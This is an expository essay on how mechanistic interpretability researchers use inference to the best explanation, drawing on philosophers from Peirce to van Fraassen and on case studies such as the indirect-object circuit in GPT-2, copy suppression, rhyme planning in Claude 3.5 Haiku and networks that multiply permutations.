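# Inference to the best explanation in mechanistic interpretability

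## Inference to the best explanation, and the evidence available inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the parts and steps inside a neural network that produce a behaviour. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers. An automatic training procedure adjusts those numbers until the outputs are good, and no engineer writes down how the program should do its task. Most work in the field concerns language models, which predict how a text continues. A researcher might want to know which parts of such a model determine which of two people a sentence is about, and what each part does.

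Such an answer goes beyond the measurements behind it. The measurements show that a part is active on certain inputs, or that disabling it changes the output, but several different mechanisms could usually produce the same readings. So researchers argue that their proposed mechanism explains the readings better than other mechanisms would. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than the available rival hypotheses.

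### The form of the inference

The usual starting point is a lecture that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave at Harvard in 1903. Peirce described an inference, which he called abduction, with two premises. Someone observes a surprising fact. If a certain hypothesis were true, that fact would be a matter of course. Peirce concluded that there is then reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. (The philosopher John Norton, who reprints the passage in *The Material Theory of Induction*, thinks Peirce gets too much credit, since Darwin had already argued this way throughout *On the Origin of Species* and had defended the method by name of its everyday use.)

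*Abduction* (Douven, 2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example from astronomy that fits Peirce's pattern well. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted if there were no planets beyond the seven then known. Newton's theory might have been false, but an eighth planet pulling on Uranus would also have made the orbit expected. Adams and Leverrier independently proposed such a planet, and observers soon found Neptune.

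Peirce concludes only that there is "reason to suspect" the hypothesis is true, and he intended the conclusion to be that weak. In Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, Douven explains that Peirce put abduction at the stage where an inquirer forms hypotheses, and left their assessment to later work, in which the inquirer derives consequences and counts how many hold up. Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that the hypothesis already appears in the second premise, so somebody must have thought of it before the inference starts, and the inference cannot be what produces it. Peirce had said nearly as much in the lecture itself. Frankfurt also considered reading abduction as a way to select which ideas deserve a test, but he rejected that reading too.

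Gilbert Harman's 1965 paper "Inference to the Best Explanation" introduced the modern name, along with a much stronger conclusion and a stricter requirement for drawing it. For Harman, one infers that a hypothesis is *true* from the premise that it would explain the evidence better than any other hypothesis would. Several hypotheses will usually explain the same evidence, so before drawing the conclusion "one must be able to reject all such alternative hypotheses". Taken literally, this requirement is very demanding, and *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* raises the possibility that in typical cases nobody can eliminate every rival, so people make the inference without the warrant Harman wanted for it.

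Many writers have treated Peirce's abduction and Harman's inference to the best explanation as the same thing. *The Difference Between Generation and Acceptance of Scientific Theories* calls this a mistake, because Peirce was describing how theories arise and Harman how to select among them. It credits the philosopher Peter Lipton with a model that covers both. In Lipton's model, an inquirer generates candidate explanations and then ranks them, and the winner must also be good enough in its own right. Lipton also distinguished the explanation most likely to be true from the one that would give the most understanding.

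Inference to the best explanation, or abduction, appeals to explanation, and Douven takes this as what separates it from induction. In a deduction, true premises guarantee the conclusion. For example, if every part in layer 5 of a network runs after every part in layer 4, then any given part in layer 5 runs after everything in layer 4. Generalizing from a sample gives no such guarantee. A researcher who finds a part active on 960 of 1,000 randomly chosen names may infer that it is active on roughly 96 per cent of names of that kind, but this inference does not address why the part is active. If the researcher goes on to say that the part is active because it helps the model remember who is in the story, that is an explanation, and the inference is abductive in Douven's sense.

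New evidence can also undermine an inference of this kind, but not a valid deduction. In Douven's example, someone sees two friends jogging together after a bad falling-out. The natural conclusion is that they have made up. That conclusion looks much weaker once you learn that they used to be business partners and still have money matters to settle.

Written out as three premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

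1. Here is the evidence E.
2. Hypothesis H, if true, would explain E.
3. No available rival explains E as well as H does.
4. So H is probably true.

The inference can fail because premise 3 covers only the available hypotheses, and the true one may not be among them. Interpretability researchers sometimes list hypotheses deliberately. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes "top-down" methods that begin by enumerating algorithms the model could be running. But such a list includes only the algorithms someone has thought of. Deciding which hypotheses belong on the list is also difficult. Harman himself, in *Competition for Evidential Support*, observed that hypotheses may compete without contradicting each other, and called the question of when they do compete an unsolved problem for this form of inference. A part of a network could well do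 two jobs, so two hypotheses about what it does may both be true. A researcher who wants them to exclude each other has to add to each that the part doesn't do the other job.

Ranking the candidate explanations is another weak point. Harman listed simplicity, plausibility, how much a hypothesis explains and how free it is of ad hoc additions, but declined to say more about them. Norton looked at standard examples from the history of science and concluded that the winner usually ranks first because its rivals fail, and rarely because of any special quality of its own. The rivals either contradict the evidence or need extra assumptions that no one has evidence for. He calls the second problem an "evidential debt". His view suits laboratory work, because a researcher can check for a contradiction or look for the missing evidence without first settling what makes an explanation good.

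The step from premise 3 to the conclusion is also a problem, because premise 3 compares H with its competitors while the conclusion is about H alone. A hypothesis can be better than its competitors and still be poor. Adding "probably" does not fix this, as Douven notes, because "probably true" is still a claim about H alone. Lipton's proviso is one repair, although there is no settled criterion for "good enough". Theo Kuipers proposed another, which is to conclude only that H is closer to the truth than the others on the list. Norton thinks everyday examples make the step look safer than it is. Bootprints in fresh snow, for instance, have no credible explanation except boots. In science, the step is safest when background knowledge shows that the list is complete, but scientists are seldom in that position.

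### What a researcher can observe

Interpretability has much better data than most sciences. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know every number in the network, can compute its output for any input, make exact observations, repeat experiments perfectly, and intervene at any point with arbitrary precision. But researchers still have to work out the mechanism, meaning which quantities matter and what the network does with them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare those quantities to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could find them.

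The **weights** are numbers learned during training, and they stay fixed whatever text the model is processing. Each weight determines how strongly the output of one part affects the input of another. A weight of 2 doubles the signal, and a weight of −1 reverses its sign.

An **activation** is the number, or list of numbers, that a part of the network produces on a given input. The same part might produce 4.1 at the word "blue" and 0.02 at "table".

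A **neuron** multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. If the weights are 2 and −1, inputs of 3 and 1 give 5, while inputs of 0 and 1 give −1, which becomes 0. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a neuron that would be easy to interpret because its activation is high at "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and changing it pushes the model towards or away from blue-related output. Many neurons instead respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated.

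**Attention heads** are components of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. They move information from one place in the text to another. At each word, a head divides its attention among the words so far, in shares that add up to one, and brings over information from them in those proportions. In "Maria lost her keys", a head at "her" might give "Maria" a share of 0.9, making information about Maria available at "her".

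What a head brings over joins a running total. Every position in the text has a list of numbers, the residual stream, to which each part adds its output and from which later parts take their input. In simplified form, for one layer:

stream after the layer = stream before it + output of the attention heads + output of the neurons

Attention heads add their outputs to the residual stream, so a researcher can remove one head's contribution without changing those of the other heads in the same layer. The layer's neurons take their input from the stream after the heads have added to it, so the neurons' output may change.

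A **probe** is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from activations. If a probe trained on activations from past-tense and present-tense sentences correctly sorts new sentences by tense, then tense is recoverable from those activations. This doesn't show that the model uses that information, and Barez and colleagues warn that it may be left over from earlier processing.

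A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions, a direction being a fixed pattern across the list of numbers. It has a large stock of directions to draw on, and training makes it economical by minimizing, on average over many activations,

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the rewritten version, z is the list of strengths with which the directions appear, and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of those strengths. λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. The activation at "Paris" might be rewritten as 3.2 times one direction plus 1.1 times another. If the texts in which the first direction is strong are full of capital cities, a researcher may label it "capital city". This label is a hypothesis about the direction, since the mathematics yields only the direction itself.

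**Ablation** means removing a part of a model, or replacing its output with a neutral value such as zero or its average over many texts. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France is", but 0.3 with a particular head ablated. The answer depended on that head in some way. If the probability doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because other parts may hold the same information or offer another route to the answer.

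**Activation patching** copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. A researcher could record a head's output on "The capital of France is" and insert it while the model processes "The capital of Italy is". If the answer swings from Rome to Paris, the head's output contained something that settles which country is in question. The usual score is the change in some measure M of the model's performance:

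effect = M(normal run) − M(run with the replacement)

Ablation fits the same formula, with a neutral value in place of the copied one.

A **circuit** is a subset of a network's parts and connections said to carry out a particular task. The standard example is a circuit that continues repeated sequences, such as by predicting C after A B C A B. Barez and colleagues recount how this works in a small two-layer model. One head copies information about each word to the next position, so the position of C holds information about B. At the second B, a head in the next layer finds the position with that information and retrieves C. Researchers call this later head an induction head, and the two kinds of head together form the induction circuit.

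### An invented case: the head that is active on names

Suppose premise 1 is that, across a thousand sentences, an attention head's output is large when it attends to a personal name and close to zero otherwise. In these sentences, names happen to be the only capitalized words after the first word.

For premise 2, the researcher writes down three hypotheses. The head may carry forward the identity of personal names only, so that the model can repeat them later. It may carry forward any capitalized word, such as "Oslo" as well as "Maria". Or it may just pass along a mark that an earlier part of the model puts on names, which nothing later uses. The thousand readings would be unsurprising under any of these hypotheses, so they can't show which one is right.

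Ablation might show whether the head matters only for people's names or also for places. The researcher writes some sentences that call for a person's name, such as "Maria and Tom went to the market, and Tom gave a bag to", where the model should answer "Maria". Others call for a place, such as "They flew from Oslo to Lima, and after a week in Lima they returned to". The researcher then replaces the head's output with its average and measures how the probability of the right answer changes.

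| Hypothesis | Right person, after ablation | Right place, after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| The head carries personal names only | falls | hardly changes |
| The head carries any capitalized word | falls | falls about as much |
| Nothing later uses the head's output | hardly changes | hardly changes |

A test on people alone would not have distinguished between the first two hypotheses. Suppose the probability of the right person drops from 0.80 to 0.35, while that of the right place drops from 0.75 to 0.73. Only the names-only hypothesis predicted both results, so premise 3 looks secure.

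It is less secure than it looks, because networks sometimes compensate for damage. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which later parts partly compensated for ablated heads, by an amount that varied from input to input. So a defender of the capitalized-word hypothesis can reply that the head carries places as well, and that a backup took over for places but not for people. This reply fits the figures, but it is an evidential debt in Norton's sense. The defender can try to supply the missing evidence by ablating the head on the place sentences and checking whether a later head starts to contribute more. Had neither probability moved, a defender of the names-only hypothesis could have made the same reply to the idle hypothesis, and would have needed the same evidence.

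A hypothesis that nobody wrote down causes more trouble. Perhaps the head signals only that a person should come next, and a different head supplies which person. Ablating the first head would then lower the probability of "Maria" and leave that of "Oslo" unchanged, as the winning hypothesis predicted. Hu and colleagues point out more generally that one intervention effect can be consistent with different accounts of what a part does. Inferring the conclusion from premise 3 would then be a mistake, even though every measurement was sound and the three candidates were ranked correctly.

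Patching can distinguish the two accounts. The researcher runs the model on the market sentence with "Susan" in place of "Maria", and inserts the head's output from the original run at the point where the model must answer. If the head carries the identity of the name, the answer should shift from Susan towards Maria. If it signals only that a person should come next, the answer should remain Susan. A shift towards Maria would rule out the signalling account but leave open whether the head carries the whole name or just its opening letters. The researcher could test this by repeating the experiment with Maria and Marta.

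## What a finding claims: the steps from a measurement to a mechanism

The experiments on the invented head measured how the output changed when somebody interfered with the head. The hypotheses were about what the head does. Published findings have the same gap, and it is easy to cross without noticing, because an ordinary phrase like "this head finds the subject" covers several claims at once. Suppose a network completes sentences in which one person gives something to another. A paper about it might make any of these four claims:

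1. This head affects which name the network gives.
2. This head copies names to the output.
3. These heads together find the repeated name, rule it out and output the other one.
4. This is how the network works out who receives the gift.

Claim 1 could be true while the other three are false. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, an online guide to judging such claims, sorts them by three levels of description that the neuroscientist David Marr set out in 1982. The implementational level describes the parts, the algorithmic level describes the procedure, and the computational level describes the problem that the procedure solves. Claim 1 is implementational, claim 3 is algorithmic and claim 4 is computational. Claim 2 goes beyond describing a part, because a label such as "name mover" also assigns the part a step in a procedure. According to the guide, most papers move from claim 1 to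 claim 2 within a single sentence, and this is the field's most common silent overclaim.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | Evidence that cannot establish it |
|---|---|---|
| A part affects the behaviour | Ablating or patching the part | A probe, or a record of when the part is active |
| The part plays a named role | Its weights, its behaviour outside the task, and tests of what its output carries | Ablation alone |
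| The parts carry out a procedure | Interventions on the links between parts, showing what passes along each | A list of important parts, however complete |
| The network solves this problem this way | Inputs on which similar problems have different answers | Any number of inputs on which those answers agree |

The last row is the least familiar. A network that answers 4 when given 2 and 2 might be adding or multiplying, and even a perfect account of its internal steps on that input would not show which. Telling them apart requires an input for which the sum and product differ, such as 2 and 3.

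### Three rungs of causal evidence

Marr's levels classify what a sentence claims. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) classifies the evidence, using a ladder of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its running example is a model that refuses some requests. Below, y stands for whether the model refuses, and h for its activations at some layer.

The first step is association. A researcher observes the model without intervening and tests whether a layer's activations, h, help predict refusal, y (whether p(y | h) differs from p(y)). A successful probe shows that they do, but not that the layer produces refusal, since something earlier in the network might affect both h and y.

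The middle step is intervention. The researcher sets the activations to a chosen value h′ and compares p(y | do(h := h′)) with p(y), where "do" marks a value the researcher imposed. Ablation and patching are both interventions. They support the claim that changing this layer changes refusal on the prompts tested. They don't show that the layer is the only route to refusal, or that the result will hold for new kinds of prompt.

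The top step is a counterfactual claim about a single run, for example that the model complied with a harmful request but would have refused if h had been different. Joshi and colleagues say that establishing such a claim takes a structural model, meaning an account of how all the relevant factors produced that run, and that patching alone doesn't supply one.

This last requirement seems easier to meet for a neural network than for a patient or an economy, because a researcher can feed in the same prompt, fix any random choices, change one activation and read off what the output would have been. But the rerun doesn't show how the activation relates to a concept. If the change makes the model refuse, it may have done so by altering the apparent topic of the request. The researcher then still doesn't know what the model would have done if it had represented the request as harmful. So the top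 rung is hard to reach mainly for claims about roles and concepts, which are the claims that researchers usually want to make.

Evidence can also be of the right kind for a claim and still fit more than one explanation. Patching may show that changing a set of parts is enough to shift the output. Calling those parts "the mechanism" also suggests that the behaviour needs them and that no other set would be enough, but several different circuits can match a behaviour about equally well.

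Joshi and colleagues checked how often papers claim more than their evidence supports by comparing the rung of the method with the rung of the language for 186 claims in 50 papers. The language was on a higher rung in 53.5 per cent of cases, or 47 per cent when they excused claims that scored high only because of conventional phrases such as "the circuit". These numbers are rough because the selection of papers was informal, a language model did the first round of coding, and the seven models that repeated it agreed only moderately about how strong each claim was (0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The coding also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted as "encodes". The study therefore measures what a hurried reader could take from a paper, which may be stronger than what its authors believe.

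### The circuit for indirect objects

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small is an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The right answer is Mary, the indirect object, and the tempting wrong answer is John, the subject. The team generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and things. They scored the model by its logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next words before it converts them into probabilities:

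logit difference = logit of "Mary" − logit of "John"

Over 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3 per cent of the time.

The team traced the circuit backwards from the output using a technique they called path patching. For each head, they took its output on a matching sentence with three unrelated names and substituted it in the original run, but only along the direct route from that head to the logits, so other heads still received the original output. This showed that three heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer) substantially raise the logit difference and two (10.7 and 11.10) lower it. This is interventional evidence for claim 1, about five heads.

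The name mover heads are the three that raised it, and the team did more work to justify that label. On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". The more they attended to a name, the more their output raised that name's logit. The team also calculated from the weights what each head would write if it attended entirely to one name. That name was among the top five words more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. So there is good evidence for "mover" from both the weights and the activations, which could have given different results. The evidence for "name" is weaker, because all of these tests used names and a head that copies any word it attends to would also have passed them.

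Something must also make the name movers attend to Mary and not to John. A head sets its attention by comparing a list of numbers called a query with each earlier position, so the team patched the routes leading into the name movers' queries and found four heads that mattered. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The team called them S-inhibition heads, with S for subject. "Inhibition" closely describes what the team measured, but "subject" goes further, because in the original sentences the subject is also the only repeated name. When the team later wrote sentences that mentioned Mary twice as well, the S-inhibition heads attended to her second mention too, so they may suppress any repeated name, whether or not it is the subject. Wang and colleagues did not analyse those sentences in detail, and they list the attention patterns of these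 heads among the things they don't understand.

The label "backup name mover head" describes how eight heads respond to an experiment, and leaves open what they normally do. When the team knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads compensated. The team gave the label to the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the knockout. In the undamaged model, only four of these closely resembled name movers, although "backup" suggests that all eight are spares. Of the other four, two copied both names, one copied John from his first mention, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

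The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Four of these classes are the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the backups and the two heads that lowered the logit difference. The other three detect the repetition of "John" and pass on its position. Wang and colleagues propose that the circuit carries out a three-step procedure: find the names, remove any that occur twice, and output the one that remains.

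The most useful evidence for this claim concerns what passes between the heads, which a list of important heads could not have shown. The team patched the early heads with outputs from sentences with different position information. This produced at least 88 per cent of the drop in logit difference that came from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name while keeping its position produced less than 8 per cent of that drop. So the early heads mostly send the S-inhibition heads the name's position, and only to a small extent the name itself.

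The procedure is still an incomplete account of the network. With every head outside the circuit knocked out, the logit difference was 0.46 below the whole model's, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the performance. The team also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the whole model to see whether the two still performed alike. They did when the team removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but a deliberate search for bad cases found sets that produced a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. The team also left the neurons out of the analysis, although the model could not do the task with all the neuron layers after the first knocked out.

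Claim 4 has the least support. In every original sentence, the person who receives the gift is also the person whose name occurs once. Wang and colleagues wrote sentences in which this is not so, by adding a remark about Mary's having a good day before John hands over the milk. The model then preferred John 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. With a similar remark about John as a control, the error rate was 0.4 per cent. The procedure predicted this weakness, which counts in its favour. Taken literally, however, it removes both names and leaves nothing to output, yet the model still preferred Mary in about 77 per cent of cases, so something outside the three steps must be helping. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* raises the broader, untested possibility that the circuit's general function is to identify whom a text refers to, with indirect objects as a special case.

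### A new label for head 10.7

Wang and colleagues called the two heads that lowered Mary's logit "negative name movers" and speculated that they helped the model hedge, since training heavily penalizes confident mistakes. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) then studied one of these heads, 10.7 (their L10H7), on ordinary web text.

They found more generally that when earlier parts of the model predict a word that is already in the text, head 10.7 attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier parts of the model predict "love" again, and the head lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. The head does the same for "Adobe", "Beijing" and "cocaine" when the model is about to repeat them by mistake. In sentences about Mary and John, the name movers predict "Mary" and the head lowers its logit,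 even though the repetition would be correct.

The weights fit this account. If the head attends to a word, that same word is among the ten whose logits it lowers most for 84.7 per cent of the vocabulary. To measure how much of the head's behaviour the label covers, McDougall and colleagues stripped the head of everything except copy suppression. They kept its output only from earlier words that the model was already predicting strongly, and from that output they kept only the part that lowers the same word. They then compared this with removing the head's direct contribution altogether:

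share explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(contribution removed)

D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from normal and is zero if nothing changed. The share was 76.9 per cent, so if removing the head's whole contribution moves the predictions by one unit, removing all of it except copy suppression moves them by 0.231.

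So the 76.9 per cent is a share of the head's effect on the predictions, averaged over web text. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, a guide about how measurements get misdescribed, mistakenly treats it as the share of prompts on which the head suppresses copies, which this experiment did not measure.

The relabelling changed claim 2, but claim 1 still holds, since patching head 10.7 still raises the logit difference in the sentences about Mary and John. The old label was accurate on the sentences it was based on, and more measurements on those sentences would not have shown that it was too narrow. McDougall and colleagues conclude more generally that a part can appear to run an algorithm for one task while doing something broader.

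Even the new label leaves about 23 per cent of the effect unexplained, and it doesn't predict exactly when the head acts or how strongly. It also doesn't explain why training produced such a head. Removing the head's direct effect took the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, which is consistent with hedging, but McDougall and colleagues point out that this could be a side effect of preventing naive copying.

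### Whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes

Both studies used a small model and explained its behaviour in terms of attention heads. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Among other things, the paper investigated how the model writes the second line of a rhyming couplet. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model answered with a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit".

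One hypothesis was that the model improvises, writing the line word by word and waiting until the end to look for a word that rhymes and makes sense. The other was that it plans, choosing a candidate such as "rabbit" before it starts the line and then writing towards it. The researchers expected improvisation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a shorter account of the work, says they set out to show that the model did not plan ahead.

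The researchers looked for the mechanism with an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one output word. Single neurons are hard to label, so they first trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's neurons using 30 million features. Each feature is active on few inputs and is often easy to label from the texts that activate it. Substituting these features for the neurons produces what *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, calls a replacement model. The nodes of the graph are features, and its arrows show how much each one contributes to the next. Researchers then prune the weak connections and group similar features by hand.

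The graph for "rabbit" is what we would expect if the model were planning. Important features were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" fed into features for "rabbit" and "habit", which in turn fed into the choice of "rabbit" at the end of the line.

On its own, though, the graph is only a source of hypotheses about the model, because it traces the replacement model. The transcoder reproduces the neurons imperfectly, and the graph fills the discrepancies with error terms that nobody can interpret. It also takes the attention patterns from the original run as given, so it can't explain why a head attended where it did. Some chains of arrows may have no counterpart in Claude. The labels and groups are the researchers' judgements, and each graph covers a single prompt. Using the graph to form hypotheses is abduction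 in Peirce's sense. The graph gave the researchers an idea they had not expected to need, and they had to test it on the model itself.

Even a test on the real model provides no evidence for a mechanism if its result is guaranteed in advance. When Lindsey and colleagues change a feature, they hold activations at fixed values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer must match the attribution graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in what the model writes.

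In the carrot poem, suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break led the model to write a line ending in "habit". Adding a "green" feature from another poem led to a line ending in "green". The same kind of intervention had no effect at any other position. Suppressing the "rabbit" features also changed the middle of the line. They had contributed to the word "like" in "like a starving rabbit", and without them the model wrote a different transition that suited "habit". The improvisation hypothesis doesn't predict this change, since an improvising model would not yet represent anything about the last word when it writes the middle.

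Lindsey and colleagues then injected the "rabbit" and "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems, and in 70 per cent of cases the model ended its line with the injected word. (One of the "rabbit" lines that they print as a success ends in "hare", so the feature may stand for something broader than a single word.) This test shows that a feature placed at the line break can control the ending, but not that the model normally puts one there. The suppression experiments are more relevant to that question, as is the finding that planned words appeared in only about half of the poems examined. For the other half, they suggest that the transcoder may have missed the relevant features, or that the model may not always plan. They also say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are a biased sample of successes. The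 study is strong evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned some rhymes, but much weaker evidence about how often it does.

"Planning" covers more than one claim. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model plans only if an internal representation causes it both to produce a later word and to write text that leads up to that word. They tested this on couplets in the open Qwen-3 models by suppressing features for one rhyme sound at the end of the first line and boosting features for another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, but the rewritten lines led up to it no better than the original lines did. So these models carried a rhyme sound forward but did little to prepare for a particular word, which is a third possibility that the original pair of hypotheses left out.

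*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) also looked for the plan, using open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Here too, an intervention worked at only one position, but that position was the end of the prompt, right before the rhyming word (or one position earlier, in one of seven setups). Improvisation would explain this just as well as planning. Jacopin then cut the prompt at the line break and let the models write the whole line, so that they had something to plan. In one model, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end of the line did not change to match it.

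In a further test that did not use features, Jacopin copied all the model's activations at the line break from a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without the copying, a difference that chance could easily produce. Jacopin concludes that the plan was "not recovered" in these models but does not call the original claim refuted, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger and planning may appear only in larger models.

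## How rival explanations are found: the dispute over networks that multiply permutations

The tests on the invented head could exclude only hypotheses that somebody had written down. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised this problem as a general objection to inference to the best explanation in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). If nobody has thought of the true hypothesis, the best one on the list is only the best of a bad lot. Anyone who believes it must also believe that the list probably contains the true hypothesis, and comparing the listed hypotheses with each other gives no reason to believe that.

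Kyle Stanford, in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), used the history of science to argue that such lists often omit the true explanation. He calls the theories that scientists failed to think of "unconceived alternatives". Charles Darwin, for example, proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and form the same parts in the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parents and offspring might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material. The evidence of the time didn't rule that idea out. Stanford found similar gaps in the work of later theorists of heredity, and inferred that the work of today's scientists probably has them too.

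Lipton replied to van Fraassen that ranking hypotheses and inventing them aren't independent skills. Scientists rank hypotheses using background theories, which were themselves once chosen over rivals. So if the rankings are any good, earlier lists of hypotheses must often have contained something close to the truth. This reply is weaker in a young field like interpretability, which has few established mechanisms to rank new ones by. Stanford's critics have objected that modern science has far more people looking for alternatives than science in Darwin's time did. Stanford answers that peer review and competition for grants discourage unusual ideas. A researcher can also complete any list by adding "or some other mechanism", but that entry predicts nothing in particular, so it is very hard to test.

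Practical advice on this problem predates the objection. In 1890 the geologist Thomas Chamberlin warned that scientists grow fond of their first explanation and then notice mainly the facts that suit it. He recommended working with several hypotheses at once so that none becomes a favourite. The biophysicist John Platt turned this advice into a procedure in his 1964 article "Strong Inference". In his procedure, scientists write down alternative hypotheses, devise an experiment whose possible results would each exclude some of them, run it, and repeat with those that remain. This works well for eliminating hypotheses already on the list, but it doesn't help scientists find one that is missing.

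In 2023 and 2024, three teams studied the same kind of small network. They could inspect every weight and try every possible input, yet each later team found structure the earlier ones had missed.

### Multiplying permutations with matrices

A permutation rearranges a fixed number of things. For example, with three cards in places 1, 2 and 3, the permutation b could swap the cards in places 1 and 2, and the permutation a could swap the cards in places 2 and 3. Multiplying permutations means carrying out one after the other, and the product ab means b first, then a. The card from place 1 moves to place 2 and then to place 3, the card from place 2 moves to place 1, and the card from place 3 moves to place 2. So ab rotates all three cards. The product ba rotates them the other way, so the order of multiplication matters.

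The six permutations of three cards form a group called S3. Roughly, a group is a collection in which the product of any two members is also a member, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. The group for five cards, S5, has 120 permutations and therefore 14,400 ordered pairs to multiply.

The networks take two permutations, a and b, and give a score to every possible answer c. They have a single layer of neurons between input and output:

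score of c = bias(c) + sum over neurons of u(c) × ReLU(l(a) + r(b))

Each neuron has its own left number l(a) for every a and right number r(b) for every b. ReLU turns negative sums into zero. The output weight u(c) determines how much the neuron raises or lowers the score of answer c when it is active.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks multiply permutations by multiplying matrices. A matrix is a grid of numbers that can describe a rotation or a reflection. Number the corners of an equilateral triangle 1, 2 and 3. Every permutation of the corners is then a rotation or reflection of the triangle, with its own 2-by-2 matrix, and multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for ab. Mathematicians call such an assignment of matrices a representation, and write ρ(a) for the matrix assigned to a. (The representations here are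 all irreducible, which means that nobody can split them into smaller ones.) The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, multiply ρ(ab) by the matrix that undoes c, and add up the numbers on the diagonal of the result. This sum is called the trace, and it is the score of c.

If c is the right answer, the matrices cancel and leave the identity matrix, whose trace in the triangle example is 2. Of the five wrong answers, three give a trace of 0 and two give −1, so the right answer scores highest.

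In S5, the counterpart of the triangle is a four-dimensional figure with five corners. Each permutation of the corners corresponds to a 4-by-4 matrix, and these matrices make up the "standard" representation. Another representation, called "sign", assigns 1 to a permutation made of an even number of swaps and −1 to one made of an odd number.

Chughtai and colleagues examined one S5 network in detail. Its scores correlated at 0.767 with the traces from the standard representation and at 0.509 with those from the sign representation, but not with those from any other. These two sets of traces accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in the scores. The weights applied to the input permutations could have used 120 independent directions but used only 17, one for the sign and sixteen for the entries of a 4-by-4 matrix. The team also recovered the entries of ρ(ab) from the neurons. Deleting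 the entries for the standard representation raised the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes, from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Replacing the relevant neurons with exact matrix entries lowered the original loss by 70 per cent.

The evidence looks thorough, since the correlations, weights and interventions all agree, but step 2 was the least certain part. Entries of ρ(ab) accounted for only 11.3 per cent of the variance in the neurons assigned to the standard representation, and the team had worked out how neurons could do the multiplication only for the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number. Oddly, over 50 training runs, the networks also learned the standard representation more often than another representation with 4-by-4 matrices, called sign-standard, although sign-standard performs better for weights of the same total size.

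### The case for cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the same set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, but concluded that each neuron helps to answer a simple question about where a single card ends up, rather than multiplying matrices.

Suppose the question is whether the product ab takes the card from place 3 to place 1. First b moves that card to some place k. Then a fills place 1 with the card from some place j. The card ends up in place 1 exactly when j and k are the same. A neuron can check this with the following numbers:

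| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left number, by j | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Right number, by k | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The two numbers cancel exactly when j equals k. In the example above, a does not move the card in place 1, so j is 1, and b does not move the card in place 3, so k is 3. The sum is 4 and the neuron is active, which correctly rules out place 1 for that card. When the sum is negative, ReLU turns it into zero, which is also the output when the numbers cancel. Another neuron, with all the signs reversed, is active in those cases.

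An active neuron then lowers the scores of the answers that its activation rules out, relative to the others. There are nine such questions for three cards and three places, and 25 for five cards, and answering all of them identifies the permutation.

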